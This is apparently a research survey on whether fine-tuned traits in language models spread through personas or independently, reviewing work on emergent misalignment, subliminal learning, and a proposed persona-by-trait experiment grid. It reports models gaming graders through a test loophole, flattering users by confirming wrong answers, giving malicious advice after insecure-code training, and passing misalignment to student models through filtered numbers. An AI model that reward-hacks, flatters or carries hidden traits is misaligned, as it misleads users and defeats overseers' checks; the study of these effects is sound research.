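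A single disposition would produce exactly this kind of line. Let *s* be the strength of the disposition in a given model. Suppose that an answer on subject *d* is unsafe whenever *s* plus some random variation exceeds a threshold *t*, and that the variation follows a bell curve of width σ. The rate *p* of unsafe answers on that subject then satisfies

Φ⁻¹(*p*) = (*s* − *t*)/σ.

Each subject can have its own *t* and σ, but *s* is the same for all of them. Eliminating *s* from the equations for two subjects gives a straight line whose slope is the σ of the training subject divided by the σ of the new one. More training raises *s* and moves the model along the line.

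In the simplest persona account, fine-tuning only changes how often a saboteur answers instead of a helper, and each gives unsafe answers at a fixed rate on each subject. The raw percentages would then lie on a straight line, but in the table they follow a curve. Going from 50% to 84% on medicine adds 15 points on home repairs, while the last 14 points on medicine add 19. The good fit after the transform is therefore some evidence against a switch between two fixed characters. It isn't evidence against an Assistant who gradually becomes worse, because *s* could equally measure how bad that one character is.

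The study can't show which of these readings is right because it doesn't vary the speaker. The same default Assistant answers the questions about medicine and the questions about home repairs.

Mukherjee and colleagues found that training only three consecutive layers changed the slope more than common methods of restraining fine-tuning, such as penalising large parameter values. Those methods had little effect on the slope, and mostly reduced spread only by making the model learn less. For unsafe advice on medicine and home repairs, the slope was 0.63 when they trained the first three layers and 0.37 when they trained the last three. Training the last three layers gave the lower slope for all ten pairs of subjects, and in 48 of 50 comparisons within single models. A model trained only in its last three layers could learn the unsafe medical advice well and still give fewer unsafe answers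 elsewhere.

By contrast, the model was about as sycophantic on new subjects as on the training subject, whichever layers Mukherjee and colleagues trained. They suggest that sycophancy generalises more easily.

Steering results don't support the idea that early layers hold the general disposition, or the character, and late layers only choose words, although the result for unsafe advice could be read that way. In Qwen2.5-14B, adding a direction for unsafe advice worked best in the middle layers, and the slope showed no consistent trend from early layers to late ones. Mukherjee and colleagues leave open why depth has an effect.

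### Traits passed on through numbers

In the evidence so far, a reader could see the trait in the training data. In *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2026) removed every visible sign of it. They told GPT-4.1 nano, a small OpenAI model, that it loved owls and thought about them all the time, and then asked this "teacher" to continue sequences of numbers. They discarded any answer that contained more than numbers and simple punctuation. They then trained a "student", a fresh copy of GPT-4.1 nano, on 10,000 of the remaining answers, without the instruction about owls. When asked for its favourite animal, the student named the owl more than 60% of the time, compared with 12% before training. Training on numbers from a teacher with no favourite animal did not have this effect.

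Misalignment also passed from teacher to student through numbers. Cloud and colleagues fine-tuned a GPT-4.1 teacher on insecure code and removed 34 numbers with unpleasant associations, such as 666, from its output. A student trained on the remaining numbers gave misaligned answers to the eight standard questions almost 10% of the time, compared with less than 1% for students of teachers trained on secure or educational code. Another student was trained on the teacher's written solutions to school maths problems, from which the researchers kept only correct solutions that looked harmless. About 8% of that student's answers were misaligned, and some recommended murder. Cloud and colleagues call the effect subliminal learning.

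Passing a preference, such as a liking for owls, from a teacher model to a student through numbers depends on the two having the same starting point. GPT-4.1 nano and Qwen2.5-7B could each pass certain preferences to copies of themselves, but not reliably to each other. Preferences did pass between GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o, and an OpenAI developer has reportedly said that these two share an initialization, meaning the parameters from which their training began. This pattern suggests that the numbers contain no hidden reference to owls, since a different model should have been able to pick one up.

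Cloud and colleagues explain this with a theorem. Let the teacher and student begin with the same parameters, and let a small training step change the teacher's by *εΔ*. On any input *x*, the teacher's output then differs from the student's by about *εJΔ*, where *J* is a matrix that describes how the outputs respond to small changes in the parameters. If the student takes one small step to reduce the squared difference, its parameters move in the direction *JᵀJΔ*, averaged over the inputs. To see whether this points the same way as the teacher's change, take the dot product of the two:

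*Δ*·(*JᵀJΔ*) = ‖*JΔ*‖² ≥ 0.

A squared length can't be negative, so the student never moves away from the teacher. Unless the product is zero, the student also improves at whatever the teacher's step was training, even if the inputs are unrelated to it. The argument fails if the two models have different starting points, because the gap between them then mostly reflects how they differed to begin with.

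The theorem covers one small training step on complete output probabilities, whereas the experiments used many steps on sampled, filtered answers. The owl teacher also had an instruction in its prompt rather than changed parameters, though Cloud and colleagues repeated that experiment with fine-tuned teachers. The theorem therefore gives a reason to expect some transmission but little basis for estimating how much.

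The student model could be inferring which character produced the numbers, which could explain part of this. The teacher is the model playing an owl-lover, so its numbers should on average be slightly more probable for that character than for the ordinary Assistant. By Bayes' rule, these tiny differences could add up over thousands of examples to strong evidence for the owl-lover. This would also explain why the teacher and student need to share a starting model, because another model's owl-lover would favour different numbers.

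Two other results make this explanation less plausible. When Cloud and colleagues put the same examples in the model's prompt, its preference for the animal did not reliably increase, even when the prompt contained the whole dataset. If the model treated the examples as evidence about the speaker, it should have been able to use them there too, as it does in many-shot jailbreaks. The effect also occurs in a small network that recognises handwritten digits and has no personas to infer. The student network saw only random noise and learned to match extra outputs of the teacher that didn't stand for any digit. It still became good at recognising digits, provided that it had started from the teacher's initial parameters or had first learned to imitate a network with those parameters.

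Subliminal learning thus shows that a trait can spread without any inference about who would have written the data, but not that the trait spreads separately from a persona. The theorem applies to everything that training changed in the teacher. The student would move towards a malicious character if insecure code had made the teacher adopt one, or towards a stronger disposition in every character if the code had produced that instead.

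Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, question how general the effect is. LoRA fine-tunes a model by freezing its original parameters and training a small correction to them, whose rank limits how complex it can be. In Qwen2.5-7B, the preference for an animal passed on most strongly at intermediate ranks, such as rank 8 for cats and rank 64 for eagles. It didn't pass on when Nief and colleagues trained all the parameters. The title is stronger than this evidence supports, since Cloud and colleagues also found the effect in a digit network too simple to need LoRA, and OpenAI doesn't disclose how its fine-tuning service works.

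Nief and colleagues also found that the preference usually disappeared when they changed the system prompt. They trained one Qwen model on numbers generated by a model that preferred wolves, using a system prompt that identified the Qwen model as ChatGPT. At rank 8, 97.9% of its answers mentioned wolves under the same prompt. Only 0.9% did when the prompt identified it as Qwen, which is lower than the 8.9% before training. If the preference were independent of the persona, it should have survived the change of name.

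Nief and colleagues attribute these figures to tokens, although the figures look like evidence of a persona-bound trait. For models trained under the Qwen prompt, they switched on the LoRA correction only at the word "Qwen" and recovered most of the preference for cats and eagles. Switching it on everywhere except at that word removed most of the effect. They also copied some of the internal activity of a model with the preference into one that had not been fine-tuned and whose prompt said it was ChatGPT, and the preference appeared there too. The name seems to trigger a signal that also works under another name. Still, a fixed prompt of meaningless sentences hardly worked as a trigger, and neither did "You are helpful". Repeating familiar tokens is therefore not quite enough, and a defender of the persona-mediated view could say that a name matters because it identifies who is speaking.

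### Erosion of safety training

Giordani argues that harmful fine-tuning weakens what the model learned in post-training, and that emergent misalignment is largely a return to how the model behaved before safety training. The persona view and the view that traits spread independently both assume instead that fine-tuning adds something to the model or selects something in it.

Giordani compared three versions of Qwen2.5-Coder-32B: the pre-trained model, the chat model, and the chat model after fine-tuning on insecure code. He gave each model a reply in which the Assistant wishes it could kill humans who are dangerous to it. The chat model gave these words a low probability, while the other two gave them similar, much higher probabilities. After the words "I wish I could", the chat model tended to continue with words like "help", and the other two were more likely than the chat model to continue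 with words like "control" and "erase". He reports that the pattern also holds on larger datasets.

He also computed how the chat model's parameters would change in response to the same insecure code with and without an educational reason for it. The two sets of changes were often at right angles or opposed, which he takes as a sign that the insecure examples train against the model's alignment. But he subtracted an average from the changes before comparing them. If that average covered both datasets, any consistent difference between the datasets would make their changes look opposed.

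If fine-tuning causes misalignment by eroding safety training, it should not have this effect on models that never had such training. Betley and colleagues fine-tuned the pre-trained version of Qwen2.5-Coder-32B on insecure code. This model answered every question with code, so they presented their usual questions as part of a small web application that the model had to complete. It gave misaligned answers at a high rate, while models trained in the same way on secure code did not. The exact rates are uncertain because harmful content and insecure code overlap in this setting. One answer, for example, was a script that displayed the words "join my cult". But a loss of safety training does not easily explain the contrast with secure code, since the model had never received that training. Wang and colleagues also report emergent misalignment in models without safety training.

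Deliberately weakening a model's safety training also has different effects from training it on insecure code. Betley and colleagues found that models fine-tuned to comply with harmful requests did so without becoming broadly misaligned. Their models trained on insecure code typically still refused openly harmful requests, but gave malicious answers to innocent questions. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) likewise treats weakened refusal and emergent misalignment as distinct failures, and warns that the usual measurements don't separate misalignment from a general loss of ability.

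If fine-tuning returned a model to its pre-trained state, both versions should also misbehave on the same questions. Zhang and colleagues found a correlation of only about 0.3 between the two versions' scores on individual questions, so the pre-trained model's scores account for roughly a tenth of the variation in the fine-tuned model's scores.

Erosion of a model's earlier safety training may still contribute. Zhang and colleagues trained models on chemistry answers that people had written on an online forum, using either the most upvoted or the most downvoted answer to each question. The downvoted answers caused more misalignment, but the upvoted ones caused some as well. Neither a malicious character nor a readiness to harm obviously explains the misalignment from upvoted answers, whereas almost any further training might disturb earlier safety training.

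The ease of reversing emergent misalignment could offer another clue. Wang and colleagues restored a misaligned model's good behaviour with a few hundred harmless examples, which suggests that its safety training was still largely intact. However, *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) attributes a similarly fast recovery largely to a difference in length between the aligned and misaligned training responses. After the researchers evened out the lengths, they could repeatedly make the models misaligned and then aligned again.

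## What experiment would tell the two apart

The most common result in this literature is that a trait trained on one topic spreads to others. This doesn't distinguish the two views, because both predict it when the topic changes but the speaker stays the same. *Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models* (2026), for example, fine-tuned models to be evil, sycophantic or prone to fabrication on one topic and tested them on others, such as health, careers and car maintenance. The traits appeared there too, although evil was weaker than the other two.

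An experiment that separates the views has to keep the trait fixed and change the persona.

### Training under one persona and testing under others

Researchers could use sycophancy as the trait, and the Assistant, a pirate, a schoolteacher and an astronomer as the personas. They would train four copies of a chat model on the same questions with flattering answers, each under a system prompt that assigns it a different persona. They would then test every copy under all four prompts, which gives 16 rates of sycophancy. A pirate may flatter more than an astronomer before any training, so they would also test the original model under each prompt and subtract its rate from the copies' rates under that prompt.

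The experiment would be worth running with two sets of training answers, because each has a confound. If the pirate flatters in pirate talk, the copies learn different vocabulary as well as different personas. Giving all four copies identical answers avoids this, but it also trains the pirate to stop sounding like a pirate.

Zhao and colleagues, who trained 120 models in a grid of this kind, give each model a score for narrowness. Let *B*(*s*; *r*) be the rate at which a model trained under prompt *r* shows the trait under prompt *s*. The narrowness of training under *r* is

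Δ(*r*) = *B*(*r*; *r*) − the average of *B*(*s*; *r*) over the other prompts *s*.

The average leaves out prompts that explicitly ask for the trait. A large Δ means the trait mostly stays in its training context. A small Δ could mean the trait spread everywhere or that the model never learned it, so the score is only informative alongside *B*(*r*; *r*).

The formula can mislead because it doesn't subtract the original model's rates. For example, a model might flatter 40% of the time as a pirate and 10% of the time as anyone else. If training it as a pirate adds 30 percentage points under every prompt, the rates become 70% and 40%. Δ is then 30, although training changed every persona equally. Replacing each *B* with the increase over the original model's rate gives the correct narrowness of 0.

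Narrowness also treats all the other personas alike, whereas the persona-mediated view predicts more flattery from a smuggler than from an astronomer. Researchers can check this by plotting the increase for each tested persona against its similarity to the trained one, and fitting

increase in trait rate = *a* + *b* × similarity,

where similarity runs from 0 for personas with nothing in common to 1 for the same persona. The constant *a* is the increase in a completely different persona, and *b* is the extra increase in the trained persona itself.

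The three cases below are invented, and in each the original model never shows the trait. The last two columns give the narrowness score for two sets of test personas, one with an average similarity to the trained persona of 0.2 and the other with an average of 0.8.

| Case | Rate at similarity 0 | Rate at similarity 1 | *b* | Narrowness, distant test personas | Narrowness, close test personas |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
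| Persona-bound | 5% | 80% | 75 | 60 | 15 |
| Trait-level | 75% | 80% | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Mixed | 40% | 80% | 40 | 32 | 8 |

If the line fits, narrowness equals *b* × (1 − average similarity), so it depends on which personas the researchers tested, while the slope *b* does not. For example, a persona-bound trait tested only on personas similar to the trained one has a narrowness of 15, while a mixed trait tested on dissimilar personas has a narrowness of 32.

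A straight line fits percentages poorly near 0% and 100%, because rates can't go past those limits. The probit transform that Mukherjee and colleagues used for topics would help here too. It is infinite at 0% and 100%, so they first add 0.5 to the number of positive answers and 1 to the number of trials, which turns 0 out of 100 into 0.5 out of 101.

Similarity between personas is harder to measure than the trait. Zhao and colleagues define the distance between two prompts as one minus the cosine similarity of their average activations. But they measure how far each training prompt is from the default persona, while this test needs the distance from each trained persona to each tested one. *Story Imprinting* (2026) controls similarity with system prompts that add a character's features one at a time. *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (2026) ranks seven personas by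 how closely their preferences match the Assistant's. Whichever measure researchers use, they should apply it before fine-tuning and exclude the trained trait. Otherwise two personas could count as similar merely because both had learned to flatter.

### Rival characters

Separately trained copies may learn a trait to different degrees. *Story Imprinting* avoids this by teaching one model about two types of character at once, each with its own marker behaviour. When someone tells them not to do something, helpful characters start talking about bees and dismissive ones about crows. The marker that appears in an ordinary chat indicates which type of character influenced the speaker.

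One marker may be easier to learn than the other, so the researchers repeat the training with the markers swapped. Suppose the Assistant first mentions bees, the helpful characters' marker, in 50% of chats and crows, the dismissive characters' marker, in 10%. After the swap, it mentions crows in 35% and bees in 25%. Across both arrangements, the helpful characters' marker averages 42.5% and the dismissive characters' marker 17.5%, so the type of character accounts for 25 points. Bees average 15 points more than crows, which is the effect of the marker itself. Without the swap, the effect of character would have looked like 40 points.

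If traits spread through personas, a system prompt that makes the model dismissive should bring out the marker that the dismissive characters had in training. If traits spread independently of personas, the balance between the markers should stay the same whichever character is speaking. The markers have to be arbitrary, because a behaviour that suited one character better would appear more often with that character regardless of the training. But results from arbitrary markers may not apply to traits like malice, which could spread to every character even if a habit of mentioning bees stayed with one type.

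### Removing the persona or the trait

If a persona carries the trait, removing the model's representation of that persona should reduce the trait. The two representations will usually overlap, because the character has the trait, so researchers need to remove one without disturbing the other. Let *p* and *t* be directions of length one for the persona and the trait. The part of *p* at right angles to *t* is

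*q* = *p* − (*p·t*)*t*.

Researchers scale *q* to length one and ablate it. Since *q·t* = 0, this doesn't change how much of the trait direction is in the activations at that layer. Swapping *p* and *t* gives the opposite ablation, which removes the trait and keeps the rest of the persona.

The experiment has to remove the persona before the layer where it would activate the trait. *Dissecting Persona-Driven Reasoning in Language Models via Activation Patching* (Poonia and Jain) finds that early layers turn the words of a persona prompt into richer representations, which middle layers then use to shape the answer. This suggests starting the removal early.

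In *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, Nadaf (2026) removed a small set of directions from a 14-billion-parameter model throughout fine-tuning, and misaligned answers fell from 27.7% to 0.0%. Removing the same number of random directions changed nothing, so the effect wasn't just general damage. But with Nadaf's directions removed, the model also failed to learn the narrow behaviour in the training data, so the result doesn't isolate what makes a trait spread. Nadaf found these "persona" directions by comparing a speaker described as dangerously reckless with the same speaker described as carefully cautious. That contrast is close to a single trait, and both views predict that removing it would reduce misaligned answers. A test of the persona-mediated view needs directions for a character who differs from the Assistant in other ways too.

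Even carefully removing a trait's direction may leave some of the trait behind. Bhandari, Naseem and Nasim (2026), in *Do Personality Traits Interfere?*, made the directions for different personality traits exactly perpendicular and found that steering one trait still affected others. *Personas Seem to Shape How Models Represent Behaviours* reports that a model encodes the same trait differently depending on the persona it is playing. That paper sets personas by prompt, so it doesn't show how a trained trait spreads, but it does mean that a direction extracted from the Assistant could miss much of the trait in the pirate. Still, personas don't seem to be completely separate. In *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences*, a measure of preferences fitted to one persona's activations predicted another persona's preferences with an average correlation of about 0.44, although the directions were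 only weakly aligned. Researchers should therefore extract the trait direction separately for each persona they test.

### Traits that only the character would explain

Researchers could train a model on one trait of a character, then test for the character's other traits that don't follow from it. For instance, they could train the model to be as mean with money as Dickens's Scrooge, using answers that hint at Scrooge but never mention Christmas or his solitary life. A general stinginess would lead the model to advise against tipping. Becoming more like Scrooge would also make it despise Christmas and prefer to dine alone. The hints are necessary because stinginess alone fits many other misers, some of whom presumably love Christmas.

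*The Assistant Axis* provides a possible checklist of 240 traits, such as "dramatic" and "acerbic", with prompts that encourage and discourage each one. Researchers could measure all of them before and after training. At the usual 5% significance threshold, about 12 traits would seem to change by chance, and it would be easy to invent a character to fit those 12. The researchers should therefore write down which traits they expect to change before they look at the results.

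Del Pinal, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent alignment and the projectability of ethical personas*, used a questionnaire in a similar way. They started with a model that would help with anything and trained it to respond safely to requests involving harassment and illegal acts. They did this with several sets of answers, each based on a different ethical theory. The model trained on consequentialist answers, which judge acts by their results, later agreed more with consequentialist beliefs than with beliefs about duty. The questionnaire covers more than safe behaviour, as this test requires. But if the training answers already gave consequentialist reasons, the model's agreement with consequentialism isn't a new trait.

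The table gives each view's predictions.

| Test | Persona-mediated view | Trait-level view |
|---|---|---|
| Same persona, new topics | The trait spreads | The trait spreads |
| Train under one persona, test under others | The increase is larger in personas similar to the trained one | The increase is about the same in every persona |
| Rival characters with different markers | Each persona mostly shows the marker of the character it resembles | The balance of markers doesn't depend on the persona |
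| Remove the persona, keep the trait representation | The trait becomes rarer, along with the character's other traits | The trait remains |
| Remove the trait, keep the persona representation | The trait becomes rarer, but the character's other traits remain | The trait becomes rarer in every persona, with no other new traits to remain |
| Measure untrained traits of the same character | They appear too | Only closely related behaviour appears |

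The rows can disagree, because the claim that fine-tuning selects a persona is separate from the claim that it binds the trait to that persona. If fine-tuning selected Scrooge without binding the meanness to him, the results on untrained traits would support the persona-mediated view, while the results under other personas would support the trait-level view.

### What could mislead the researchers

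The prompts "You are a nurse who enjoys helping patients" and "You are a nurse who enjoys hurting patients" differ by one word but describe different people. If a trait trained under the first also appears under the second, the model may be responding to shared words, much as the name "Qwen" triggered a love of cats in the work by Nief and colleagues. A better set of test prompts would include a paraphrase of the training prompt with almost no words in common. A persona-bound trait should still appear under the paraphrase and mostly disappear when "helping" becomes "hurting". Researchers can apply a similar check to activations. Nadaf extracted directions for writing style and topic as well as persona, and about 82% of his persona structure lay outside the style directions.

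A further problem is that a system prompt may add a role to the Assistant without replacing it. *Many Are My Names* (2026) examines features that produce the Assistant's characteristic behaviour when researchers strengthen them. On average, these features were active in 82% of samples when the model spoke as the Assistant and in 57% when it played someone else. A feature for being an artificial system was active in 47% to 99% of samples, depending on the role. Some of this activity may come from the roles themselves, since one of the four was a robot, and a kind nurse might well share other features with a helpful Assistant. Still, if the Assistant is partly present in every role, its traits could carry over into all of them.

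One remedy is to check how deeply the model has adopted each role. *personascope*, a set of measurements still in development, is meant for this. A simpler check is to ask the model "Are you sure?" In *when role playing do models believe what they say*, a role-playing model challenged in this way said that the luminiferous aether, a substance 19th-century physicists believed in, was beyond its competence. Emergently misaligned models stood by their misaligned claims about half the time. A prompted pirate may therefore be a much shallower character than one produced by fine-tuning. Researchers could fine-tune the test personas into the model too, or they could take a pre-trained model that never learned to play the Assistant and introduce each persona with sample dialogues.

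Some roles call for the trait. A courtier flatters without being told to, so leaving out prompts that explicitly request flattery isn't enough. If the courtier already flatters 70% of the time, training can add at most 30 percentage points, and the increase will look small however far the trait spreads. Other roles suppress the trait, which can make it look persona-bound. Zhao and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B to accept harmful requests, and it then accepted all of them without a system prompt. When a prompt told it to refuse, it still accepted 26.2%, while the original model accepted none under the same prompt. The large drop shows that the model was following the instruction, but training still had an effect, since the original model refused every request. The best test personas have no particular reason to show or avoid the trait, and they show it about equally often before training.

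Fine-tuning can also damage a model's general ability to play roles. Costa and Vicente had models answer 30 questions about morality as each of 100 personas, ten times per question. They measured consistency as the inverse of how widely a persona's repeated answers varied. Across four models, consistency fell by an average of 75% after training on insecure code, which means roughly four times as much variation. It fell by 60% after training on secure code. If training makes a model play the pirate and the astronomer in much the same way, a trait will appear in both whether or not it was tied to one of them. Ordinary ability tests would not reveal this damage, since none of the four models lost detectable accuracy on a general knowledge test after the insecure-code training.

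Harmless training causes so much of the damage that comparing the fine-tuned model with the original isn't enough. Researchers also need to compare it with a copy trained on the same questions, under the same prompts, but with ordinary answers. They should check features of each role that are unrelated to the trait, such as whether a model playing a pirate still knows how to sail and gives the same opinions when asked twice.

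### Can the persona-mediated view fail?

These tests can't tell the two views apart if "persona" is loose enough to fit any result, and some definitions are that loose. *Persona Cartography* (2026) treats personas as positions in a space of behavioural traits, such as openness and agreeableness. Any change in one of those traits is then a change of persona by definition, so no such change could count against the persona-mediated view. A commenter on *Concrete research ideas on AI personas*, a list of proposed projects, counts "wikipedia article" as a persona, though the commenter later narrows the definition to sources that resemble people. The list also includes the question of whether any mathematical definition of a persona would give "crisp predictions".

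Defenders of the persona view can also explain either result after the fact. If only the pirate flatters, they can say that the flattery is bound to the pirate. If the astronomer flatters too, they can say that part of the pirate persona carried over to the astronomer, or that training created a new astronomer who flatters.

A stricter definition blocks most of these replies. *personascope* defines a persona as the character the model is currently speaking as, together with that character's goals, beliefs, values and traits. For the tests, such a character also has to meet these conditions:

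- Researchers can identify it before fine-tuning, from its behaviour or from the model's activations.
- It has several traits that don't follow from the trained one.
- Researchers can tell whether it is active without looking at the trained trait.

On this definition, the persona-mediated view is wrong about a trait if training the pirate persona to flatter makes the astronomer persona flatter just as much, while the astronomer otherwise behaves as before and shows none of the pirate's other traits. It is also wrong if the trait still spreads after researchers remove the pirate's representation early enough and confirm that the pirate's other traits are gone.

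The experiment does not require settling the philosophical question of what a persona is. *Fictionalism about Personas* distinguishes three claims about a model: that it really has the persona's mental states, that it simulates the persona, and that it generates the persona as a fictional character. All three are compatible with either column of the table.

Leakage from the Assistant is the hardest reply to rule out, because Marks and colleagues proposed it for independent reasons. But if the Assistant is present in every role and the pirate isn't, a trait trained into the Assistant should reach the pirate more easily than a trait trained into the pirate reaches the Assistant. Under the trait-level view, there is no reason for the direction to matter. The grid therefore has to include training under personas far from the Assistant, and those rows are the most informative. A defender who says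 that every persona leaks equally into every other is making the same prediction as the trait-level view.

The trait-level view also has to be stated more strictly. Its defenders already have to accept that a trait can show more strongly in contexts that resemble the training. If a similar speaker counts as a similar context, the view would also fit a trait that gets stronger as the persona becomes more like the trained one. An experiment can refute the view only if the view implies that changing the speaker makes no difference when the topic, format and wording of the prompt are kept as similar as possible.

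## Whether a trait trained under one persona appears under others

In November 2025, OpenAI noticed that ChatGPT had started mentioning goblins in its answers. According to OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026), use of "goblin" rose by 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1, and use of "gremlin" rose by 52%. The habit was harmless, but it grew in later models, and the company eventually traced it to training under a single persona.

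ChatGPT let users choose from several personalities, including Nerdy, whose system prompt began "You are an unapologetically nerdy, playful and wise AI mentor to a human". During reinforcement learning, one reward signal favoured responses that suited this personality. OpenAI compared how this signal scored responses to the same task with and without the words "goblin" and "gremlin". In 76.2% of the datasets it checked, responses with those words scored higher.

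The reward applied only when the Nerdy prompt was present. OpenAI tracked how often the model mentioned the creatures during training, with and without the prompt. As mentions increased with the prompt, they increased by nearly the same proportion without it.

It matters that this is a proportion. Suppose, with invented figures, that goblins go from 2% to 10% of answers under the Nerdy prompt and from 0.02% to 0.1% elsewhere. Both rates rise fivefold, but the first rises by 8 percentage points and the second by less than a tenth of a point. One could say that the habit had spread everywhere or that it had remained almost entirely within the Nerdy persona. The gap was also large in ChatGPT's actual traffic, where Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of responses and 66.7% of goblin mentions, so mentions were about 78 times as frequent per response under Nerdy as elsewhere.

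The trait-level view predicts an equal proportional rise under every persona. If training adds the same amount to a rare word's log-odds under each persona, it multiplies the word's rate by nearly the same factor in each. The persona that initially used the word most therefore gains the most percentage points. If the habit had been specific to the Nerdy persona, its rate under other personas should have stayed about the same.

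But the production history has too many confounding factors to settle the matter. OpenAI reuses responses from reinforcement learning as examples for supervised fine-tuning, and a search of GPT-5.5's examples found many that mentioned goblins, gremlins, raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons. If those examples no longer carried the Nerdy prompt, the company was also teaching the habit to the default persona directly. GPT-5.5 never launched with the Nerdy personality, yet it mentioned goblins more than GPT-5.4 did. The Nerdy persona is also an AI that helps people, so it may not differ much from the Assistant.

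### Four behaviours under fifteen prompts

Zhao and colleagues cite the goblins as a motivation for their experiments, which use small open models and far more personas. In their Persona Hierarchy Model, a chat model has one default persona, which still influences its behaviour when a prompt assigns it another, "local" persona. Training under a prompt that brings out a persona close to the default changes the part that personas share, so the new behaviour spreads, whereas training under a more distant persona mainly changes the local part, so the behaviour stays there.

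They trained four behaviours:

- For goblins, the model learned from answers to ordinary requests that all mention a goblin.
- For concise reasoning, it learned from short, correct solutions to maths problems.
- For sycophancy, it learned from the greatest-common-divisor examples that Wichers and colleagues had used, in which the user is always right and gets praised. The test was how often it confirmed wrong answers.
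- For reward hacking, it learned from answers that exploit the stated method of grading. The test counted programs that passed the visible checks and failed hidden ones.

They trained Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on each behaviour under 15 different system prompts, producing 120 separate models. Most of the prompts describe characters, such as an angel who radiates divine love, a merchant, a secretary and an amnesiac. Within each behaviour, the training examples were the same under every prompt. This kept the wording constant, but some examples didn't suit the character in the prompt. Qwen3-4B had written the goblin answers while playing a nerdy mentor, so the models trained under the angel and secretary prompts also learned to talk like a nerdy mentor.

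Zhao and colleagues measured how far a prompt is from the default by comparing the model's average activations on web text with and without that prompt. The distance is one minus the cosine similarity of the two averages. They used activations at the last token of the input, in a band of middle layers, and computed the distance before fine-tuning so that the trained behaviour couldn't affect it.

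The further a training prompt was from the default, the narrower the behaviour tended to be. Averaged over the four behaviours, the correlation between distance and narrowness was 0.72 for Qwen and 0.59 for Llama, which leaves roughly half the variation unexplained for Qwen and two-thirds for Llama. (The abstract says that narrowness rises with similarity to the default, but the paper measures distance.) The rank correlations, which give less weight to outlying prompts, were lower, at 0.60 and 0.47. Zhao and colleagues claim only that distance predicts which training contexts will give narrower results, and they note that the relation is stronger for some behaviours than for others.

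Some of the rates are more informative than the correlations. The table below compares training without a system prompt, where the default persona answers, with the average for training under three other prompts.

| Behaviour | Trained under the default, tested under another prompt | Trained and tested under that other prompt | Trained under that other prompt, tested under the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
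| Goblins | 40.2% | 63.8% | 0.4% |
| Sycophancy | 60.5% | 67.1% | 46.1% |
| Reward hacking | 74.2% | 78.0% | 27.0% |

When a model was trained to mention goblins as its default Assistant persona, goblins appeared in 40.2% of its answers under prompts not used in training. When it was trained to mention them under one of those prompts instead, they almost never appeared elsewhere. Leakage from the Assistant persona would produce this asymmetry, which is strong evidence against a strict trait-level view, at least for goblins.

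By contrast, models that learned sycophancy under another prompt still confirmed wrong answers 46.1% of the time outside that prompt, not much less than models that learned it under the default. Working out how much of this came from training would require subtracting the original models' rates, but the difference from goblins is large. Reward hacking falls between the two. How far a behaviour spreads therefore depends on the behaviour as well as the persona, and there may be no single answer for traits in general.

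The goblin figures seem to contradict OpenAI's account, particularly because one of the training prompts was the opening sentence of the Nerdy prompt itself, and under that prompt the narrowness of goblins was 61.9 points. The contradiction is partly a matter of scale. In the table, goblins were about 160 times as frequent under the training prompt as under the others, and the ratio in OpenAI's traffic was 78. Both habits would look narrow in percentage points alone, but a company with a vast number of conversations would notice even a rate of 0.4%.

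Reinforcement learning may also spread behaviour more than imitation does. In a separate experiment, Zhao and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B by reinforcement learning on programming problems, under a prompt that described an expert Python programmer. The grader accepted any test function that the model wrote for itself, provided the function ran without an error. The original model never used this loophole. After training, the model used it in 49.8% of its answers under the programmer prompt. The behaviour also appeared outside its training context, in 41.8% of answers without a system prompt, 54.7% as "a helpful assistant", and 53.6% under a prompt that told the model not to cheat. However, none of the four conditions involved an unusual character, and every problem mentioned the function that made the cheat possible, so the cue for the behaviour was always present.

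### Which part of the input the behaviour depends on

In a chat model's input, a few marker tokens follow the user's message and open the Assistant's turn. These markers are the same in every context. Zhao and colleagues suspected that they carry the default persona's influence, while the system prompt's tokens carry the local persona's influence.

To test this, they used activation patching. They ran each fine-tuned model under its own training prompts and replaced its activations, one layer at a time, with those of the original model on the same input. In some runs they patched the positions of the system prompt and the start of the user's turn, and in others the markers. If the behaviour then becomes rarer, the changes that fine-tuning made at those positions were helping to cause it.

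Patching had the most effect in the middle layers. In models with narrow goblin habits, patching the system prompt removed much of the behaviour, while patching the markers did little. The model that had learned about goblins as "a helpful assistant", and mentioned them widely, showed the reverse. For reward hacking, patching the markers had more effect in most models, but the effect of patching the system prompt grew as the behaviour became narrower. In one model that had learned to cheat as "a helpful assistant", patching the markers at layer 16 lowered cheating from 72% to 46%.

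Part of this result was guaranteed, since a habit that appears only under the merchant prompt must depend on that prompt somehow, and one that appears under every prompt can't depend on the details of a particular prompt. The experiment also shows that the narrow models rely on changes at the prompt's own positions. This wasn't guaranteed, because later tokens can draw on earlier ones. Information about the merchant could have reached the markers and triggered the habit there, in which case patching the markers would have removed narrow habits too. The method doesn't identify what the activations represent. The state at the markers could represent a default character who likes goblins, or a liking for goblins that isn't tied to any character.

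### Moving a prompt towards the default

Correlation and patching don't establish whether distance from the default makes a behaviour narrow. Zhao and colleagues therefore tried to change that distance by training in two stages, then examined how widely the behaviour from the second stage spread.

In one version, the first stage taught a behaviour under the default persona and the second taught one under another prompt. When both stages taught goblins, narrowness after the second stage was 4.8 points, against 63.5 points without the first. Most of this drop occurred because the first stage alone had already made goblins common across prompts. But the second stage also raised the rate under prompts outside its own training context from 46.4% to 68.0%, whereas without the first stage it produced a rate of only 0.4% there. If large models behave the same way, this would help to explain the goblins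 in ChatGPT. Once the default persona has picked up a habit from reused examples, rewarding the habit under one personality may spread it much further than it otherwise would.

The cases in which the two stages taught different behaviours are more informative. After a first stage on goblins, sycophancy learned under another prompt had a narrowness of 7.4 points instead of 20.7. Goblins have no obvious connection with sycophancy, so the first stage must have changed something more general. This stage also moved the other prompts' average activations closer to the default's, as expected under the Persona Hierarchy Model.

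But the first stage may simply have damaged the model's ability to role-play, a kind of damage Costa and Vicente call "persona-model collapse", and so made it less responsive to system prompts. That would also bring the prompts' activations closer together and make later habits spread, even with no particular persona underlying them.

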